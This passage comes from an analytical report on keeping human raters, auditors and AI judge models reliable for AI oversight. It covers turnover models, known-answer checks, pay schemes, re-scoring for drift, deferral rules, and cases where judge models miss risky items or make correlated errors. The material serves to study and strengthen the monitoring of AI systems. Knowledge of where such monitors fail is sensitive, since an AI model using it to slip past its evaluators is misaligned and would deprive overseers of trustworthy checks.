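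Most of these auditors will presumably be new to auditing AI companies. Selection can't have improved the group yet, so its quality depends on recruitment. Selection will also work slowly, because an auditor who completes two audits a year takes a long time to build a useful track record.

### Comparing the remedies

If an operator drops the lowest-scoring tenth of its pool each round, the plateau is ((1 − r)/r) × 0.195 × ρσ above the recruits' level. The table applies this formula to pools with different replacement shares (r), all starting with a score accuracy (ρ) of 0.5. Each figure is the plateau's height above the original recruits' level.

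| Starting r | No change | Halve r | Raise ρ to 0.8 | Recruit people 0.3σ better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39σ | 0.88σ | 0.62σ | 0.69σ |
| 0.3 | 0.23σ | 0.55σ | 0.36σ | 0.53σ |
| 0.6 | 0.07σ | 0.23σ | 0.10σ | 0.37σ |

At r = 0.3, halving turnover looks slightly better than improving recruitment, but it is difficult because the operator's own removals account for ten of the 30 percentage points. To bring r down to 0.15, resignations would have to fall from 22% of the remaining members per round to less than 6%. Halving only the resignations gives 0.39σ.

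Better recruits also help sooner than halving turnover does. If a pool at its 0.23σ plateau starts taking better recruits, it reaches about 0.46σ after four rounds, compared with 0.38σ if it halves turnover instead. With quarterly rounds, the pool with better recruits stays ahead for almost four years. An operator could get most of the 0.3σ gain by choosing the best of five applicants instead of the better of two, if its entry test has a 0.5 correlation with skill.

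More accurate scores help least in this comparison, and they can require many more checks. If a single item has the reliability of 0.05 assumed for forecasting questions, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 means checking about 34 items per member each round instead of six or seven. For a pool of 1,000, that is about 27,000 extra checks per round. But accurate scores have other uses that the formula doesn't include, such as setting pay and weights.

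The order changes with the circumstances:

- When turnover is very high, recruitment matters most, because few members stay long enough for selection to work. At r = 0.6, better recruits add almost twice as much as halving turnover.
- When few people leave, accurate scores become more valuable. At r = 0.15, raising ρ to 0.8 adds 0.33σ, more than the improvement in recruits.
- When the best people leave, retention comes first. If those who resign are 0.3σ better than the remaining pool, the plateau at r = 0.3 is only 0.03σ, and halving r raises it to 0.45σ.
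- When the weakest people leave, retention matters less. If those who resign are 0.3σ worse, halving r raises the plateau from 0.43σ to 0.65σ, which is less than better recruits would add.

None of this helps if the members all make the same mistake. The formula measures average skill, so a developer whose raters share a preference for confident but wrong answers needs a different remedy.

### Where the tools come from

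Most of the practical tools come from other fields. The table shows the closest evidence for each.

| Tool | Main purpose | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Items with known answers | More accurate scores | Paid online image tasks |
| Repeated items | More accurate scores | Existing preference data for AI training |
| Pay linked to measured quality | More effort | Mathematical model of AI raters |
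| Re-scoring old items | Detecting drift | Exams and online fact-checking |
| Overlapping cohorts | Passing on skills | Laboratory groups and pigeons |
| Cautious weights for newcomers | Better aggregate judgment | Forecasting |
| Written standards | Consistency | AI labeling projects, with mixed results |
| Retention pay | Lower turnover | A petrochemical company |
| Deferral rules | Sending cases to the right judge | Simulated experts |

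No published study appears to have applied any of these tools to an oversight workforce and followed its quality as people came and went.

### Checking raters' work

An operator can mix items with known answers into a rater's ordinary work and count how many she gets right. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024) lists these control tasks among the usual methods of managing labelers, along with entry exams, regular audits and written guidelines. Most of these researchers work for Toloka, a data-labeling company, so the list is a good guide to practice, but they don't test which methods work.

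Short tests give imprecise scores. If a rater is right 90% of the time, her score has a standard error of about seven percentage points on a 20-item test and three on a 100-item test. Easy test items can also miss a decline in the rest of her work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that nine people who labeled simple images for a research dataset passed its attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of the session.

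Preference ratings are harder to check because careful people may legitimately disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to monitor raters: comparing a rater's choices with an expert's, and checking whether the rater's choices are consistent with one another.

In their model, a rater considers a share η of the pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose a careful rater always gives the same answer when she sees a pair again, and the expert is like any other careful person. If a share p of careful people prefer one answer, then:

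chance of repeating her own choice = (1 + η²)/2

chance of agreeing with the expert = (1 + η(2p − 1)²)/2

Suppose 73% of careful people agree on each pair, and an operator wants to tell apart two raters, one careful 80% of the time and the other 60%. The raters repeat their own choices 82% and 68% of the time, but they agree with the expert 58% and 56% of the time. Because their rates of agreement with the expert are so close, the operator would need roughly 60 times as many expert checks as repeated pairs. If 95% of careful people agreed on each pair, the operator would need only about three times as many.

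Repeated pairs do not catch every poor judge. Someone who always picks the first answer looks perfectly consistent unless the operator swaps the order. A contractor who passes every pair to the same AI model, or a careful person who has misunderstood the criterion, may also look consistent. The operator therefore still needs expert checks, preferably on pairs where almost all careful people would agree.

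### Paying for quality

Liu and colleagues also ask how pay should depend on these checks. A rater knows how much effort she makes, but the company sees only her results on n checked samples. A bonus scheme pays her a fixed sum if she passes a threshold, while linear pay rises steadily with her measured quality.

Both schemes provably approach what the company could achieve if it observed quality directly, but at different speeds. If the company checks n samples, the shortfall from that ideal is roughly proportional to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and to 1/n under linear pay. Checking 100 samples instead of 25 shrinks the shortfall to about 42% of its previous size under the bonus and to 25% under linear pay. No other scheme can improve faster than linear pay in this model.

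That result depends on raters being able to vary their effort by small amounts. Earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues found that a bonus is best if people choose among a few fixed levels of effort, such as working carefully or not at all. Neither result accounts for people quitting. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, most workers who could see a strict accuracy requirement quit after falling below it. Linear pay has no such threshold and might therefore lose fewer people, but nobody appears to have tested this with AI raters.

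### Checking whether the standard has moved

When a new group of teachers grades this year's essays, a higher average could mean better essays or more lenient grading. An exam board can have the new graders re-score some of last year's essays without seeing the original marks. The essays haven't changed, so any consistent difference in marks comes from the graders.

An AI developer could do the same. Suppose raters gave a model's answers an average of 70 points in January, and a partly new pool gives a newer model an average of 76 in July. The July pool also re-scores 200 of January's answers and gives them an average of 74. Four points of the six-point rise then come from more generous scoring, and two from improvement in the model. If the differences between the new and original scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the four-point shift is about one point.

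The developer can learn more by separating stayers' scores from entrants'. If stayers still score the old answers at 70 and entrants score them at 78, the entrants apply a different standard. If both groups score them at 74, the whole pool's standard has changed, perhaps because the instructions changed. Neither result shows which standard is right, so experts would have to examine the items whose scores changed most.

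Item response theory can also estimate how strict each grader is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, applies the theory to eight safety benchmarks, but it analyzes the models taking the tests, not the people or models grading them.

A related precaution is to run an old model on the new test. When OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations in September, it also published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, so readers can compare later models with GPT-6 Astra on the same tests.

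Re-scoring might also reveal errors caused by working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. Raters would still agree, so agreement checks wouldn't reveal the problem. This is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare ordinary answers. A developer could test the hypothesis by having rested raters re-score items from a stressful period.

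### Bringing people in and keeping them

With overlapping cohorts, new raters start before the old ones leave, and both groups label some of the same items. The operator can then measure how the newcomers differ before relying on them, and the experienced raters can explain difficult cases. A supplier that closes one project and later starts another with different people loses this opportunity. But overlap also lets experienced raters pass on their mistakes. In the 1961 experiment with the point of light, an exaggerated estimate persisted through several replacements after the people who introduced it had left.

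Newcomers also need a starting weight. An operator can base it on the earlier formula for regression to the mean, but with the average for past entrants in place of the group mean, because a pool that selects well is usually better than its recruits. If a newcomer scores ten points above the average entrant on five checked items, and the reliability is 0.21, the operator should treat her as about two points better than that average. If she has the same lead after 100 items, when the reliability is 0.84, the operator should treat her as about eight points better. But this rule gives a dismissed rater a reason to return under another name, so the operator also has to verify identities.

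Written standards help a pool keep its knowledge after members leave, although people don't always follow them. Some of IBM's external workers still described the steps of their task in the wrong order after writing more than 100 conversations. An operator can find such misunderstandings by asking raters to explain some of their decisions.

Savings on recruitment could cover part of the cost of retention pay. If r falls from 0.3 to 0.15 in a pool of 100 raters, the operator needs 15 fewer recruits each quarter. If recruiting and training each one costs $1,000, an invented figure, the operator saves $15,000, enough to pay each of the 85 stayers an extra $176 that quarter. The petrochemical company's records suggest that pay growth keeps high performers if it depends on performance. A flat bonus would also encourage weak raters to stay, although regularly removing them would limit the damage.

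### Deciding who should judge each case

An AI system that screens content can decide some cases itself and pass others to a person. Under a learning-to-defer rule, it passes a case to a person when that person is more likely to be right than the system is. Most such rules treat each person's accuracy as fixed.

Mou and colleagues let the rule change as the person's accuracy changes. They cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If a model gives a 77% probability that a scan is healthy, the old rule would make the same choice at both times. The new rule could send the scan to the radiologist early in the morning and leave it to the model late in the morning.

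The system estimates a person's current accuracy from whether her recent decisions were right. It consistently outperformed the standard rule in tests on ordinary images, chest X-rays and hate speech. Hate-speech moderation is similar to AI oversight, but the experts in all three tests were simulated. In the image test, their accuracy followed the rises and falls in real people's accuracy.

Under the rule, the system learns about a person only from the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending them after a bad spell, it can't detect that she has recovered. An operator could prevent this by sending everyone, including newcomers with no record, a few cases at random. Mou and colleagues designed their method for experts who change over time rather than for new arrivals, though they cite related work on unfamiliar experts and on groups whose membership changes.

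### When nobody knows the right answer

Many of these tools need verified answers, but some oversight questions have none. For example, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell better proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. Checking the answers would have required carrying out the research, so the paper uses experienced researchers' preferences instead.

They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The scorers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Chance agreement would be 50%.

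| Judgments included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seemed to help only when the researcher was very confident afterward, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons. A company could use this method to create items with reliable answers, but it would get few for the difficult cases where its reviewers most need guidance.

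For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models performed about as well as chance. Each model's margin of error is around ten percentage points, so their ranking is uncertain.

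Some failures had identifiable causes. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the researchers reversed the order of two proposals. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, although the written instructions told them not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Changing what the judges saw therefore worked better than relying on written instructions, which they didn't always follow.

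Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But general ability did not guarantee good judgment here, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

These results don't prove that the models' choices were worse, because the researchers' preferences could be wrong. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also points out that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had few resources. But laboratories have little evidence that their models can replace experienced researchers on this task.

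### When failures are rare

A judge can seem accurate and still miss every serious failure. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a judge who never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge model's labels with one person's on 54 items, 11 of which involved a safety risk. The labels agreed on 72% of all items but on none of the 11 risky ones. Labeling everything as safe would have produced 80% agreement. The same person also wrote the items, so the study can't show how often judge models fail in general, but it shows why operators should report results for dangerous cases separately.

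Rare failures also make it hard to identify good reviewers. An operator needs roughly 50 failures to estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share that a reviewer catches. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, the reviewer would have to read 50,000 conversations, and she might leave before finishing them. If the operator plants failures in 5% of her conversations, she needs to read only 1,000. However, planted failures test how well she catches familiar kinds of failure and may be a poor measure of how well she notices new ones.

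### Judging models that keep improving

Experience with last year's models may not prepare an evaluator for this year's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it considered its hardest test of models' hacking ability. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported the first attempts by models at this test, and both models in the title solved it. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards for the test. Once the strongest models can solve a test, evaluators can learn little from it about how much more capable the next ones are.

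Selection alone can't keep up with this kind of change. If the skill that a task requires rises by 0.1σ per round, the 0.23σ that selection adds at r = 0.3 offsets just over two rounds of that increase. After that, the judges need to learn more, or the pool needs recruits who know more than earlier ones did. Recent experience with new models may therefore matter more than a long record with old ones.

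AI judges could improve along with the models they judge, but they can't yet take over all of an evaluator's work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Replacing a judge model

Even if a company runs thousands of copies of one judge model, they count as a single member for turnover, because installing a new version replaces every copy at once. That makes r equal to 1, so the formula gives a plateau of zero above the entrants, meaning the pool is exactly as good as the new model. The company loses the benefit of having tested and corrected the old version, except where it carries over the instructions or training data.

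The copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If a new version misreads a certain kind of request, adding more copies won't average out the error. A human pool with r = 0.3 keeps seven tenths of its members after a round, and the judgments of those who remain can expose a sudden change.

A newer judge isn't always better. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI models for robots respond to danger, and compares five judge models with the consensus of two human experts on 400 responses. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more often than the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did. In the test of longer sequences of actions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrongly passed three of the 51 responses that the experts had failed.

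Because software is easy to copy, a company can test a new judge more thoroughly than a new employee. It can run the old and new models on the same archived items and send their disagreements to experts. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of 1,000 items, and experts side with the new one on 45 and the old one on 35. The new model appears one percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance, but switching to it would change 8% of the verdicts and make it hard to compare this month's safety results with last month's.

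A company could reduce the disruption of switching models by giving the new model a tenth of the cases at first and having the old model judge them too. Using judges from different developers would also help, provided they don't make the same errors. These precautions require access to the old model, which the company may lose if another developer withdraws it.

### Small permanent staffs and large changing pools

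A small permanent staff can gain experience, discuss difficult cases and remember how earlier models behaved. Training them is also worthwhile, because they stay long enough to use what they learn. A large pool can process far more material and include people with many backgrounds and languages. Its turnover lowers average skill, but newcomers may notice mistakes that long-serving colleagues have all learned to make.

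Suppose ten experts each have an error variance of 0.5, and the correlation between their errors (κ) is 0.4. By the earlier formula, the expected squared error of their average is 0.23. For a pool of 500 people with twice the individual variance, it is about 0.20 if κ is 0.2, but 0.30 if κ is 0.3. So the pool is better only if its members' errors are sufficiently independent, and making it larger would hardly change the result. If many members consult the same AI model, their errors may become correlated enough to remove the pool's advantage.

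The comparison also depends on the task. A reward model combines thousands of people's judgments, so many individual mistakes cancel out. But a flagged conversation may have only one reviewer, and in that case the expert's error is half the pool member's. With κ at 0.2, it would take three pool members judging the conversation to do slightly better than one expert.

Many organizations could combine a small staff that writes the standards, settles the known answers and re-scores old items with a larger pool that does most of the rating. IBM's comparison of internal and external workers gives this arrangement some support, since the group in direct contact with the researchers improved more, but those workers also had more experience and a different pay scheme. A small staff is also vulnerable to turnover, because a departing expert may be the only person who knows why the team settled a difficult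 case as it did.
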